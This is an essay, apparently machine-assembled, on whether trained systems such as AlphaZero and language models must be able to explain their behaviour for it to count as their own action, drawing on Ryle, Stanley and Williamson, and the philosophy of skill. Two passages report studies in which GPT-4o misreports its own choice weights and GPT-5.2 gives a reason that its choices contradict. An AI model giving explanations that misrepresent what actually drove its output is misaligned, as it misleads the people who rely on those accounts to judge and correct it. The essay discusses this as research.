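# Whether a learned policy must be able to explain what it does for its behaviour to count as its own action

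## What the question asks

People often do things well without being able to say how, and the explanations they do give are sometimes false. Philosophers have long asked whether a person's behaviour counts as their own action only if it comes with knowledge they could put into words. The question also applies to trained computer systems, because training can produce skilled behaviour in a system that gives no explanation of it or gives a false one.

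A fielder running in to catch a ball adjusts his speed so that his gaze keeps tilting upward, more and more slowly, until the ball arrives. In *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010) asked people how their gaze moves during such a catch, and most described it wrongly, often with confidence.

AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess engine, and lost none. AlphaZero takes in a board position and outputs numbers, and it has no way to produce a sentence.

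In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained the language model GPT-4o on example choices, such as one between two condos, that followed hidden numerical weights for features like ceiling height. The weights behind the model's later choices correlated closely with the hidden ones (.84, where 1 is perfect). When the researchers asked the model how heavily it was weighing each feature, its answers correlated less closely with the weights behind its choices (.54).

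Whether the catch, the chess move and the choice of condo each count as the agent's own action depends on what "able to explain" requires, what "own" means, and what training puts into a system.

### What a learned policy is

A policy is a mapping from situations to actions. It takes a state s and gives a probability for each available action a, usually written π(a|s). The state is whatever information the system currently has about its situation. For AlphaZero it is the board position, and for a language model it is the text so far, with the possible next words or pieces of words as the actions. A learned policy is one that training has stored in the system's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output for each input.

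Training adjusts those numbers. In a given state, the system tries an action or a teacher supplies an example of one. If the action earns a reward or matches the teacher's, the training algorithm changes the parameters slightly to make that action more probable in that state and the alternatives less probable. The algorithm repeats this many times.

A policy with two situations and two actions is enough to show this. The light is red or green, and the system can stop or go. It holds four numbers, a preference H for each combination of light and action, and all four start at zero. To get probabilities from preferences, raise e (about 2.718) to each preference and divide by the total for that light:

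π(stop|red) = e^H(red, stop) / (e^H(red, stop) + e^H(red, go))

Every preference is zero, so each action has a probability of one half. Suppose the light is red, the system happens to stop, and it receives a reward of 1. A standard update raises the preference for the chosen action by the step size, times the reward, times one minus that action's probability. It lowers the preference for the other action by the step size, times the reward, times the other action's probability. With a step size of 1, the preference for "stop" rises by 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 and the preference for "go" falls by 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

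| Light and action | Preference before | Probability before | Preference after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, stop | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Red, go | 0 | 0.50 | −0.5 | 0.27 |
| Green, stop | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Green, go | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

A second reward for stopping at red would raise the 0.73 to 0.82. The system now tends to stop at red, though it holds only four numbers. An onlooker can read the sentence "stop at red" off the table, but the system contains no such sentence and didn't need one to behave this way. The numbers also don't show why stopping is the favoured action. The same formula would have produced the same four numbers if the system had gone at red and received a penalty of 1. A single demonstration of stopping would also have produced them, under the usual rule for learning from examples.

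Nobody can read AlphaZero's policy off a table, because it uses the same parameters for every position. It is trained without any description of good play, starting from random parameters and the rules of the game. Training adjusts the network's move probabilities toward the moves favoured by the program's own look-ahead search, and its forecast of the result toward the actual loss, draw or win.

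Language models are a less clear case because their training text contains many sentences about how to act, but a model's report is still one of its outputs. GPT-4o's choice of a condo and its later account of that choice come from the same parameters in two different states, and an update that makes the right choice more probable does not necessarily make the right account more probable. In the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, the hidden weights never appeared in the training examples. The model's reports of them were still far better than chance, so learning to choose had some effect on the reports. The researchers leave open whether the model was introspecting or had picked up, as a side effect, a disposition to give roughly the right numbers.

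### Four things "articulable" may demand

In this report, something is articulable if the agent could state it accurately when asked, even if it never does. This definition leaves open what the agent must be able to state, and some people who ask for an explanation want more than the ability to state something.

Some views require *prior consideration*, meaning that the agent must think of a rule or a fact before or while acting. Carl Ginet's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, is of someone who leaves a room by turning the knob and pushing the door automatically, without thinking that this is how the door opens. She knows that it is, uses that knowledge, and could presumably tell you if you asked. So an agent can use a fact, and be able to state it, without considering it. Psychologists have evidence that reflecting on the principles of an activity makes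 people worse at it. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* explains that inferring from this that experts do not use knowledge of facts at all requires a further premise, that using such knowledge requires active reflection on it. Ginet's example is a reason to doubt that premise.

AlphaZero is a hard case. In chess it searched about 80,000 positions a second before moving, but it is not obvious whether searching positions amounts to thinking of facts about them.

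A *statable method* is an account the agent can give of how the act is done. The fielder has the skill but no true account of this kind. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a learner watches a swimmer while the instructor says, truly, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The learner now has a true sentence about how to swim but still cannot swim. An agent can therefore have either the skill or the statement without the other, so having one does not show that it has the other.

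*Awareness of the act* is the agent's knowledge or belief that it is doing a particular thing. It does not require knowledge of the technique. An essay on expertise at Minds Online quotes the basketball player Larry Bird, who said that he often passed the ball without realising it until a moment or so later. The fielder, by contrast, knows that he is catching a ball.

A *statable reason* is an account the agent can give of why it acts. The same essay quotes Walter Payton, an American football player, on the moves that people asked him about: "I don't know why I did something. I just did it." Unlike Bird, who for a moment did not know what he had done, Payton knew what he had done but not why. He presumably knew he was running to get past the defence, but he could not say why he made one swerve rather than another. Both remarks are athletes' recollections, so they are limited evidence.

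An agent can also give a reason that does not fit what it does. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave the language model GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to drive on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which does not fit that principle. With only one answer to each version, the difference may partly reflect chance, and the researchers picked the pair as an example of a badly misleading explanation from a set in which explanations mostly helped.

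### Lacking words and lacking knowledge

An agent that fails to explain itself may lack the words or the knowledge, and the failure alone doesn't show which. REINS's *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?*, a blog post about a forerunner of AlphaZero that plays the board game Go, says that the program cannot discuss its play or write any of it down, and concludes that "it has no idea how it does it". That may be true, but silence is poor evidence for it, because neither AlphaZero nor its forerunner has any way to output sentences. A grandmaster who had lost her speech to a stroke might be just as silent about her games, and nobody would infer from that alone that she had no idea how she won them.

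A better test gives people the words and then checks whether they have the knowledge. Reed and colleagues explained to one group of their catchers what the angle of gaze is, and gave another group seven descriptions to choose from straight after each catch. Eight of the nine people in the second group still missed the right description for a ball they had just caught at eye level. Everyone knows the words "up" and "down", so these people did not lack the vocabulary. Something in them tracked the angle well enough to steer their running, but they could not report it. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether to call that something knowledge.

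Some of what drives behaviour is not the sort of thing that anyone reports. Reed and colleagues discuss an objection from the psychologists Shanks and St. John, who considered speakers who use their grammar correctly but cannot state its rules. Suppose the rules are held in the connection weights of a neural network. Nobody can report connection weights, so Shanks and St. John argue that the speakers' failure to do so does not demonstrate implicit knowledge (knowledge that controls what people do but that they cannot report). Similarly, asking a trained system to state its method cannot sensibly mean asking it to recite its parameters, just as it doesn't mean asking a person to list her synapses. An agent might instead report what its parameters respond to, such as whether a gaze is rising or falling or, for a chess program that could talk, an exposed king. Reed and colleagues answer the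 objection along these lines, since people can in principle say whether they are looking up or down.

Suppose engineers trained a second network to translate AlphaZero's internal activity into English. The sentences might well be true, but it would be harder to say whether they expressed something AlphaZero already knew or something only the second network had inferred, as an observer might. GPT-4o can write English without a second network, so a lack of words cannot explain its wrong reports.

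### Three senses of "its own action"

The weakest sense is that the behaviour is *attributable* to the system, and not to an accident or to another agent. Wittgenstein asked what is left over if one subtracts the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise my arm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the contrasting example of a sleeper whose arm goes up because someone tickles him. Attribution in this sense does not require a human being, since a cat stalking a bird acts in a way that a fire burning a log does not. Behaviour can also come from something in the agent's mind without being attributable to the agent. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and who is so unnerved by this wish that his grip loosens. The wish caused the movement, but letting go was not something he did. If an operator overrides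 AlphaZero and enters a different move, that move is attributable to the operator.

A stronger sense is that the behaviour is *intentional*. A clown who tumbles on purpose and a clumsy man who trips may make much the same movement, but only the clown does it intentionally. Whether an action is intentional also depends on how it is described. In another of Davidson's examples, a man flips a switch, which turns on the light, which alerts a burglar. On Davidson's view, these are three descriptions of one action, which was intentional as flipping the switch and as turning on the light, but not as alerting the burglar. Anyone who says that an agent must be able to put an intentional action into words therefore has to say under which description. The fielder can correctly report that he is catching the ball, but not that he is keeping his gaze rising at a decreasing rate, though he is doing both.

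The last sense is that others can hold the system *to account*. They can properly ask it to answer for what it did, and can blame, correct or excuse it based on its answer. Attribution is not enough for this. A pounce is attributable to the cat, but nobody asks the cat to justify it. Intention is not always necessary. A driver who runs a red light because he is distracted does not do so intentionally, but he still has to answer for it.

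Each of the four demands can be applied to each of the three senses, which gives twelve questions, and answering one does not answer the others. Holding someone to account consists largely of asking why and weighing the reply, so the demand for a statable reason has some force there. It has much less force when the only issue is whether the sleeper raised her arm or the tickler made it go up. Awareness of the act seems closest to intention. It sounds odd to say that a man is intentionally passing a ball when he has no idea that he is passing it, though Bird's remark gives some reason to doubt this.

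AlphaZero is the hardest case for attribution, because it cannot state a method or a reason, or report what it is doing. If any of these abilities were required for its moves to count as its own, the moves that beat Stockfish would seem to belong to nobody, since AlphaZero's programmers did not choose them. One can accept that result or take it as grounds for dropping the requirement. GPT-4o raises more of a problem for accountability. It will give a method and a reason when asked, but the reason may be false, and anyone who judges its choice by a false reason is assessing grounds on which it did not choose.

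## Whether knowing how requires thinking of a rule or knowing a fact

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued that an action can be intelligent without a prior thought about how to do it, such as a chess player saying "control the centre" to herself before she moves. If every intelligent action needed such a thought first, he argued, nobody could ever begin. He called his opponent "the intellectualist", but philosophers now use *intellectualism* for a slightly different view, that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact about a way to do it. *Anti-intellectualism* is the view that know-how is not a kind of knowledge of facts, and is often an ability or disposition. A person can know a fact without thinking of it, so showing that intelligent action needs no prior thought may not refute modern intellectualism.

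### Ryle's regress

Ryle starts from the observation that people can think well or badly, as they can do anything else. Bengson and Moffett (2011), in *Two Conceptions of Mind and Action*, quote a 1949 passage in which Ryle asks why someone with a practical problem thinks of the one maxim that fits it rather than a cooking recipe or a rule of logic. Thinking of the recipe would have been silly. So the thinking that comes before an intelligent act must itself be intelligent. If it is intelligent only because of earlier intelligent thinking, the agent must do that thinking first, and so on without end. Ryle compares this to borrowing, which would be impossible if nobody had any money.

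The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version that bears directly on know-how. It has three premises:

1. Anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some fact.
3. To use one's knowledge of a fact, one must contemplate that fact.

Suppose a cook makes an omelette. The first premise implies that she uses her knowledge of how to make one, and the second that this knowledge consists in knowing some fact, perhaps that eggs set in a hot pan. The third implies that she must contemplate that fact. But contemplating a fact is also something she does, so she must use her knowledge of how to contemplate it, which consists in knowing a further fact, which she must contemplate too. She would have to contemplate infinitely many facts to make the omelette. Cooks do make omelettes, so at least one premise is false. Opponents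 of intellectualism reject the second premise, that know-how consists in knowing facts.

Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, argues that modern readers have misunderstood what Ryle was arguing against. Ryle wanted to know what makes an action intelligent, and he rejected the idea that a bodily movement is unintelligent in itself and gets its intelligence from a mental cause. His 1949 argument does not depend on any claim about what know-how consists in. On Small's reading, the argument still applies if the supposed cause is a wordless inner state instead of the thought of a rule. Ryle's own account is that an intelligent act is a single act done in a certain manner, just as a graceful dance has no extra movements that an awkward one lacks.

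### Using a fact without contemplating it

Ginet objected to the premise that using knowledge requires contemplating it, giving the example of a person who opens a door automatically on her way out. Ginet concluded that Ryle had shown only that people can act on knowledge without contemplating it, which is compatible with the view that know-how is knowledge of facts. According to the encyclopedia, some scholars think Ryle meant to show only that people can act this way.

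The philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who revived intellectualism in 2001, also objected to the premise that anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses such knowledge, but a clumsy man who trips does not. Cath (2019), in *Knowing How*, credits them with the further example of digestion, which people do without knowing how. Stanley and Williamson therefore restricted the premise to intentional acts. With that restriction, the regress continues only if contemplating a fact is always intentional, and it need not be. A driver who brakes because the light is red uses her knowledge that it is red, and if she contemplates that fact at all, she does so unintentionally. The philosopher Alva Noë replied that she might contemplate it intentionally but unconsciously. That is possible, but the regress requires it to happen every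 time anyone uses knowledge, and there is little reason to believe that it does.

Bengson and Moffett also defend intellectualism against the regress, but they doubt that intention is the right place to draw the line. A person can intentionally contemplate the proposition that the number of stars is odd, but it would be strange to call this clever or stupid. They argue that the intellectualist needs a piece of knowledge that produces an intelligent act without the agent having to apply the knowledge intelligently. They describe two ways this might happen. Someone who recites "righty, tighty; lefty, loosey" before loosening a bolt applies the rule herself, though applying it may take no intelligence. In the case of the door, some process within the person may put her knowledge to use without her doing anything. They point out that Ryle needs something similar, since on his view an intelligent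 act is the exercise of an ability, and he cannot require people to exercise every ability intelligently.

Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, rejects this defence. Philosophers appealed to knowledge of facts to explain why people act well. If an automatic process applies the knowledge, she argues, then the process explains why the knowledge suits the occasion, and nobody has explained the process. She is right to ask for more detail, but her objection does not rule out such a process, and people seem to rely on one when they open doors automatically all day.

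### The regress without contemplation

Using the right fact about a doorknob is easy, but a chess player has to use the right fact out of many. Ryle imagines a clever player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all but still plays stupidly. The maxim he needs does not occur to him at the right moment, or it does and he cannot see how to apply it. Another fact about when to apply the maxim would not help, because he might fail to apply that one as well.

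This suggests a regress that does not mention contemplation. Its new premise is that using knowledge of a fact also takes know-how, which is distinct from that knowledge. If all know-how is knowledge of facts, this know-how is knowledge of a second fact, and using that takes further know-how. Intellectualists can again reply that people often use what they know by something like a reflex, which takes no know-how. Stanley adds that the premise would also be a problem for Ryle's view, because if using knowledge of a fact takes know-how, using know-how presumably does too.

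Both replies assume that an automatic process cannot itself be intelligent or stupid. Stanley says explicitly that an agent's mind can call up the relevant knowledge well or badly, but not intelligently or stupidly, because it does so automatically. Brian Weatherson disagrees in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress*. Forgetting a friend's birthday is automatic, but it is also stupid. Weatherson also imagines someone who has to say whether a party will go well. The host is good at parties, but she has invited Jack, who usually ruins them. It is smart to stop and remember that Jack is away in Ohio, but it would be stupid to stop and consider an alien invasion. If what comes to mind can be smart or stupid, then a reflex that supplies the right fact is part of what needs explaining, and the regress starts again.

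An intellectualist might say that the smart person knows which considerations are relevant, and that this knowledge guides her directly, without her having to call it to mind. Weatherson grants that this is coherent and would stop the regress, but he objects that people often have the knowledge without the skill. Suppose Bob is working on a hard puzzle about functions of rational numbers. He knows that it often helps to rewrite such puzzles in terms of pairs of whole numbers, and he would say so at once if asked. But nobody asks, the idea never occurs to him, and he fails. Alice, by contrast, knows that the money she has already spent on a video system is no reason to keep it, but she cannot stop thinking about the money. Such cases make it hard to believe that the skill of attending to the right things is the same state as knowing which things are relevant.

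Skill without the knowledge is harder to find. Weatherson describes Ross, an economics student who picks the right model for an exam question because he believes, absurdly, that its assumptions are literally true. Weatherson thinks that Ross is skilled at choosing models but does not know that this one is relevant, since he is right only by luck. He admits that one could object, for instance, that Ross does know it, or that his luck shows he has no skill.

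If the skill is not knowledge, a sceptic may ask what puts the skill to use, and whether that requires another skill, and so on. Weatherson answers that skills are dispositions, and that a disposition needs nothing further to put it to use. When a hammer strikes a piano string that tends to sound middle C when struck, nothing else is needed to make it sound. He allows that knowledge is also partly a disposition and could in theory end the regress the same way, but he thinks it rarely does in practice, because people constantly face more considerations than they can review.

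According to the encyclopedia, intellectualists can also answer the regress by distinguishing two senses in which a performance may "manifest" know-how. Know-how may guide the performance, or the performance may merely be evidence of know-how, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age without being guided by it. A driver's remembering to check her blind spot could be intelligent in the second sense, as evidence that she knows how to drive, and then nothing needs to have guided it. This blocks the regress, but it doesn't explain her remembering at the right moment, which is a large part of what makes her a good driver. Ellen Fridland makes a related objection in *Problems with Intellectualism* (2013), arguing that Stanley cannot both end the regress with automatic mechanisms and adequately explain skilful action.

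The regress refutes the claim that every intelligent act needs a prior act of intelligent thinking, which almost nobody now defends. Weatherson's cases make it likely that skill involves more than knowing facts, but they do not show that know-how is never knowledge of a fact. Weatherson himself accepts that skills depend on factual knowledge, and that people who say someone "knows how" to do something are often reporting such knowledge.

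### Rules of inference and written working

Ryle took another regress from Lewis Carroll. A pupil accepts that if it is raining the match is off, and that it is raining, but does not conclude that the match is off. His teacher adds that if both statements are true, the match is off. The pupil accepts this too but still draws no conclusion, and the teacher can go on adding statements for ever. The pupil lacks the ability to move from statements he accepts to a new one, and no further statement will give him that. In Ryle's words, "Knowing a rule of inference is not possessing a bit of extra information". Logicians can write the rule down, but people could reason correctly before Aristotle wrote down any rules, and a pupil can memorise the formulas and still argue badly.

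Stanley has replied that the pupil doesn't really understand the word "if", because anyone who understood it would be disposed to draw the conclusion. This reply depends on a disputed theory of meaning. Even if the reply is correct, Stanley concedes a good deal to Ryle, since understanding "if" then includes being disposed to do something.

Practical instructions have the same limit. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, observes that following a set of instructions is itself a skill. The reader must already know, for example, what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If this skill required further instructions, the reader would need instructions for following those too, and so on. People must therefore be able to exercise some skills without instructions.

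A language model that writes a chain of thought, or working before its answer, is in a similar position. Suppose someone asks a model to multiply 17 by 24, and it writes that 17 times 20 is 340, that 17 times 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. It has written no working for 17 times 4 or for the decision to split 24 into 20 and 4. It could have added a sentence about why splitting the number helps, but that sentence would have had no working either. The model produces each word from the text so far, so earlier words can influence the next one, but the step from them to the next one takes place inside the network. The first word of the working has no working before it. So even if every step is intelligent, written reasoning cannot be what makes every step intelligent.

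Putting a rule in the model's instructions does not change this. A model told to split the larger number has one more sentence in its input, much as Carroll's pupil has one more statement on his list. The network still has to get from that sentence to 20 and 4.

The choice to split 24 into 20 and 4 seems clever in itself, even though it takes only a few words, because a weaker reasoner might not have thought of it. One could object that intelligence belongs only to the calculation as a whole, which seems right for a single word like "is" but less so for a choice like this. The regress is also compatible with denying that any of the steps is intelligent, because it shows only that written working cannot be the source of all intelligence.

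The argument allows that written working can be useful. Someone who needs paper for long division still does each small step in her head, but she would get lost without the paper. The argument also leaves open what happens inside the network between one word and the next. An intellectualist could say that the network holds knowledge of facts and uses it automatically, as Ginet's example suggests people do. The argument doesn't settle whether trained networks hold such tacit knowledge, or whether the written working matches what actually produces the answer. But it does remove one reason to doubt the intelligence of a system like AlphaZero, which writes nothing before it moves. If intelligence required stating a rule beforehand, the model that multiplies 17 by 24 and the person with the paper would fail that requirement too.

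### Know-how as knowledge of a way

Stanley and Williamson say that someone knows how to do a thing if and only if there is some way of doing it that she knows she herself could use. They do not say that people must think of facts before they act. They first argued for their view from grammar. "Mary knows where her piano is" is true if Mary knows a fact that answers the question "Where is her piano?" "Mary knows how to play the piano" seems to have the same form, so it should be true if she knows a fact that answers the question "How could she play the piano?" One answer is enough, so a person who knows a single recipe for pasta knows how to make pasta.

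Critics point out that the French say *Marie sait nager*, "Marie knows to swim", with no word for "how", and that Russian has a verb for this kind of knowledge that never takes a "that" clause. Intellectualists reply that if such a sentence correctly translates the English one, both must be true in the same circumstances, whatever their grammar. Carlotta Pavese defends this reply in *Skill in Epistemology II*, but she too thinks the best case for intellectualism is not linguistic.

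The learner who knows from her instructor that she could swim the way the swimmer does may still drown if she falls into the pool, so she is a counterexample to the definition as it stands.

Stanley's later answer depends on what "could" means. The instructor means that the learner could swim that way after training. To know how to swim now, she would have to know that she could swim that way in her present physical state, which isn't true. But suppose that Mary, a strong swimmer, loses her memory and forgets how she swims, though her body has not changed. Someone shows her a recording of herself swimming the day before and tells her, correctly, that she can swim like that in her present state. She now knows the fact Stanley requires, but it seems that she would still drown.

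The better-known answer is that the learner and Mary know the right fact in the wrong way. Philosophers call the way someone thinks of a thing a *mode of presentation*. A woman may think of a street both as a line on a map and as the view from her front door without realising that they are the same street. Stanley and Williamson say that know-how requires thinking of a way of acting under a *practical* mode of presentation. The learner thinks of the swimmer's strokes only as movements she is watching. Critics have called the notion obscure. John Koethe suspects that it presupposes know-how, so that the theory says only that someone knows how to swim if she knows a way of swimming as a person who knows how to swim knows it.

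Pavese tries to clarify the notion by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task down into operations that the machine can already execute, and combines them in ways that it can also execute. For a wheeled robot that can turn either way, "forward, turn right, forward" is a program. For a robot that can turn only left, it is only a description of the route, and the program must be "forward, turn left three times, forward". On Pavese's view, an agent thinks of a task practically when she represents it through instructions whose every step she can carry out. For the learner on the poolside, "move like that" does not break down into anything she can do.

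This meets the charge of obscurity fairly well. It also explains why know-how may be impossible to put into words, since an agent can execute instructions of this kind without having words for them, and why people learn to swim gradually, since acquiring the operations takes practice. But it builds the ability into the theory, because anyone who represents a task practically can, by definition, perform every part of it. Bengson and Moffett say that intellectualists owe an account of how such a state can produce intelligent action without turning out to be just a disposition to behave. Pavese can reply that the program represents the task, and that a representation can be accurate or inaccurate in a way that a bare disposition cannot. Whether every skilled agent has such a representation is partly an empirical question, and the comparison with programs does not settle it.

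### Know-how as ability

An anti-intellectualist can simply say that the drowning learner does not know how to swim because she is not able to. On Ryle's version of this view, know-how is a disposition that an agent acquires through practice and can keep improving, and that shows in many kinds of behaviour. A good swimmer can cope with a current, notice another swimmer's faults and adjust when she gets cramp. This distinguishes know-how from a mere habit, such as always stepping into the pool left foot first.

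However, having an ability is not enough for know-how. In an example by Katherine Hawley, Susie wants to annoy Joe and believes her smoking annoys him. Whenever she smokes, she taps on the cigarette pack without noticing. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he can't stand the tapping. Susie annoys Joe every time she tries, so she has a reliable ability to annoy him, but it seems wrong to say she knows how to.

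Intellectualists can say that Susie lacks know-how because she has a false belief about what annoys Joe, but one can agree that she lacks it without accepting intellectualism. Most writers on both sides say she lacks know-how because she does not annoy Joe intentionally. She tries to annoy him, but her success has nothing to do with her plan. Anti-intellectualists can therefore say that know-how is the ability to do something *intentionally*. In Kieran Setiya's version, someone who knows how to do a thing is disposed to do it under the guidance of her intention.

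There are also apparent cases of know-how without ability. A pianist who loses her arms still seems to know how to play. In an example Cath cites, people can no longer make Christmas pudding because an explosion has destroyed the world's sugar, but they still know how to make it. The usual reply, which goes back to Hawley, is that know-how requires success only in normal circumstances. The cooks would succeed if they had sugar, and the pianist if she had arms. This reply works less well for Louis, a mathematician who knows a method for finding any digit of π. He knows how to find the digit in position 10^46, but he would not succeed in any normal circumstances, because the calculation is too long for any human being. One can say that Louis knows only a method for finding digits in general, but this seems to avoid the example, because the method is the same for every digit.

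Pavese uses a case about chess to argue that even the ability to follow rules perfectly is not enough for know-how. Miriam, blind from birth and brilliant with numbers, has never heard of chess. She learns a set of algebraic rules that happen to be equivalent to the rules of chess. Later she gains her sight and comes across a chessboard. She works out two ways of matching her rules to the pieces. One gives chess, and the other gives a game in which the king and queen have swapped roles. She can play either game flawlessly, but she does not know which one is chess, so Pavese says that she cannot intentionally play chess and does not know how to play it. She lacks a fact that someone could tell her in a sentence. A defender of the ability view might reply that Miriam knows how to play the game but does not know its name. This seems true under one description of what she is doing, and it is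 not clear why the description that uses the word "chess" should be the one that matters.

### The argument from intentional action

Since both sides connect know-how with intentional action, intellectualists have tried to build an argument on that connection. It has two premises:

1. Anyone who does something intentionally knows how to do it.
2. Anyone who does something intentionally knows, of some means, that it is a means by which they could do it.

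If both are true, an agent who acts intentionally always has know-how and knows a fact about means. Intellectualists say the best explanation for this is that knowing how consists, at least in part, in knowing such a fact.

Almost everyone accepts the link between intentional action and know-how, so the argument depends on the claim about means. Many philosophers of action hold that acting intentionally requires a plan, and that a plan includes a belief about how to carry it out, but the argument needs this belief to be knowledge. John Gibbons defends the stronger requirement with examples of luck. Nobody can intentionally win a fair lottery, and someone who cuts a wire at random and happens to defuse a bomb has not defused it intentionally. He argues that these successes are not intentional because the person does not know a way to succeed. Some philosophers disagree about the cases, or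 think that a lack of control explains them equally well.

A belief that is true by luck also seems to be enough for know-how in a case Cath describes. Charlie learns to change a light bulb from a book. Its disgruntled author filled it with misleading instructions, but the page on light bulbs happens to be right. Charlie's belief about how to change a bulb is therefore true by luck, so on most accounts it is not knowledge. Yet Cath finds it natural to say that Charlie knows how to change a bulb. If that is right, know-how can rest on a true belief that falls short of knowledge. Stanley replies that we ordinarily speak of people with lucky answers as knowing things in other cases too. For example, a child in a classroom who happens to hold the note with "Vienna" on it may count as knowing the capital of Austria.

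Setiya's objection is more fundamental, because it challenges the need for belief. A man whose hand was paralysed has recovered but does not realise it. He tries to clench his fist without believing that he can or will succeed, and it clenches. He seems to have clenched it intentionally. Clenching a fist is also a basic action, one that an agent performs without doing anything else to bring it about, so it is hard to say what means he could have had a belief about.

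Pavese reports two replies. The first is that the man must have had some confidence, however little, that his hand would move, or he would not have been acting intentionally, and that a degree of confidence can amount to knowledge of a probability. This saves the claim about means but makes it much weaker, because knowing that there is some chance that one's fist will clench falls well short of knowing that this is a way one could clench it. The second reply is that plans are made up of basic actions, and a person cannot plan around an action that she does not believe she can perform. That is true of planning, but the man with the injured hand tried to clench his fist without any plan that depended on its clenching.

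Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without more argument. Intentional action may require two separate things, an ability and some knowledge of means. Cath notes that some recent defenders of the ability view accept that the relevant abilities bring knowledge of facts with them. They deny only that know-how consists in that knowledge.

### Knowledge that nobody puts into words

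Ryle insisted that an agent can act intelligently without first considering a rule, and his intellectualist opponents accept this. Stanley's defence of intellectualism depends on it, because he stops Ryle's regress by arguing that knowledge can guide action without deliberation. Whether an agent, human or machine, considered a rule first is therefore a poor test of whether it knows what it is doing.

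Intellectualists say that an agent who acts well without stating any rule still knows facts, though she may never have put them into words. Ryle had already rejected this idea as an evasion when discussing the suggestion that a skilful chess player who has never studied theory knows the maxims "implicitly". He said that the player might not recognise the maxims if someone read them out, and that a person who acknowledged them all could still play foolishly.

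Modern intellectualists can meet part of this complaint. Their idea of knowing a fact is more active than the one Ryle attacked, because it includes being disposed to act on the fact. Weatherson denies that skill is knowledge, but he agrees with them here. He says that if Alice's reasoning never took account of the principle that past spending is irrelevant, nobody would say she knew it. How much of the disagreement remains depends largely on what belief is, and in particular on whether a person can believe something she would not acknowledge. Tanney suspects that some of it is about words. Her puppy has learned to sit on command, and she sees no difference between saying that he knows how to sit when told and saying that he knows he should.

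Ryle held that a method governs any intelligent performance, and that it is always possible in principle to state why the performer tends to succeed, but he did not say that the performer has to be the one who states it. In *The Concept of Mind*, he compares people who use concepts well but cannot describe the rules for their use to people who know their way about their own parish but cannot draw or read a map of it. An intellectualist would say that such a person knows, of each turning, that it is the way to the church, while an anti-intellectualist would say that she can find the church. Either description could be true of her whether or not she could give a visitor directions.

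## Whether a skill must come with an explanation

A villager who can find the church but cannot draw a map of the parish has an ability, but Plato held that an ability like this falls short of a craft. In his *Gorgias*, Socrates distinguishes a craft from a knack, which people pick up through experience, and refuses to call anything a craft if its practitioner cannot give an account of it.

### What the account must contain

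Socrates's example of a craft is medicine, because the doctor has studied the body and can say why each treatment works. He calls cookery only a knack, because the cook remembers what has pleased people but cannot say why. Socrates is arguing with teachers of rhetoric, and he wants to show that rhetoric is a knack too.

He is asking for an account of causes, not a description of technique. A pastry cook who could describe every movement of his hands would still have only a knack, while a surgeon who could not describe hers might have a craft, provided she could explain why the operation helps. A demonstration would not be enough in either case.

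Aristotle also ties craft to causes. At the start of the *Metaphysics*, he describes someone who knows from experience that a remedy helped Callias, and Socrates, and many others with the same illness. A person with the craft of medicine knows what kind of patient the remedy helps, and why. Aristotle takes the ability to teach as a sign of this knowledge. But he also says that people with experience often succeed more than people who have only the theory, because a doctor has to cure Callias and not mankind in general. So for Aristotle, knowing the cause makes someone wiser, but it is not what makes a treatment work. (According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars still disagree about how he and Plato related craft to experience.)

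Julia Annas, a scholar of ancient philosophy, defends a modern version of the requirement in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), where she compares moral virtue to practical skill. She argues that a learner must do more than copy. For example, an apprentice electrician who has watched her teacher wire one house needs to know why the cables went where they did before she can wire a house with a different layout, and a skilled teacher can tell her. A demonstration cannot replace this explanation, because it does not show which features mattered and which were particular to that house.

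This argument is good for electricians but less convincing for fielders, who run to meet balls on paths they have never seen before without anyone having explained how. Annas can reply that catching is a knack and that she means something more demanding. That is a reasonable use of the word "skill", but it means that an explanation is not the only thing that lets people cope with new cases.

Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer ask for much less in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013). They divide a motor skill into knowledge of what to do and motor acuity, which is the precision that movements gain with practice. They regard the first as knowledge of facts, but they do not regard motor acuity as knowledge. They think knowledge of what to do is necessary because skilled action is under the agent's rational control. A tennis player can choose when to serve and where to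 aim, whereas nobody chooses when their pupils contract. Someone who doesn't know what to do to start a serve has no skill at serving, however precise her arm movements are.

Stanley and Krakauer do not require the player to explain her serve. Elsewhere Stanley argues that know-how can always be stated, in a thin sense. His example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a punch-drunk boxer who can only act out how he fights a left-handed opponent and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." He knows that this is true. People express plenty of ordinary factual knowledge the same way, as when a plumber picks up a wrench and says, "This is the tool for the job."

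The encyclopedia raises the difficulty that a boxer may use only part of his method at a time, so pointing to what he is doing may not pick out all of it. Counting demonstrations as statements also sets too low a standard. A fielder can say "I catch it like this" while catching a ball, and he will be right even if everything else he believes about his method is wrong. Almost anyone with a bodily skill can do the same, so doing so doesn't show whether they know anything about how they do it.

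### Knowing more than one can tell

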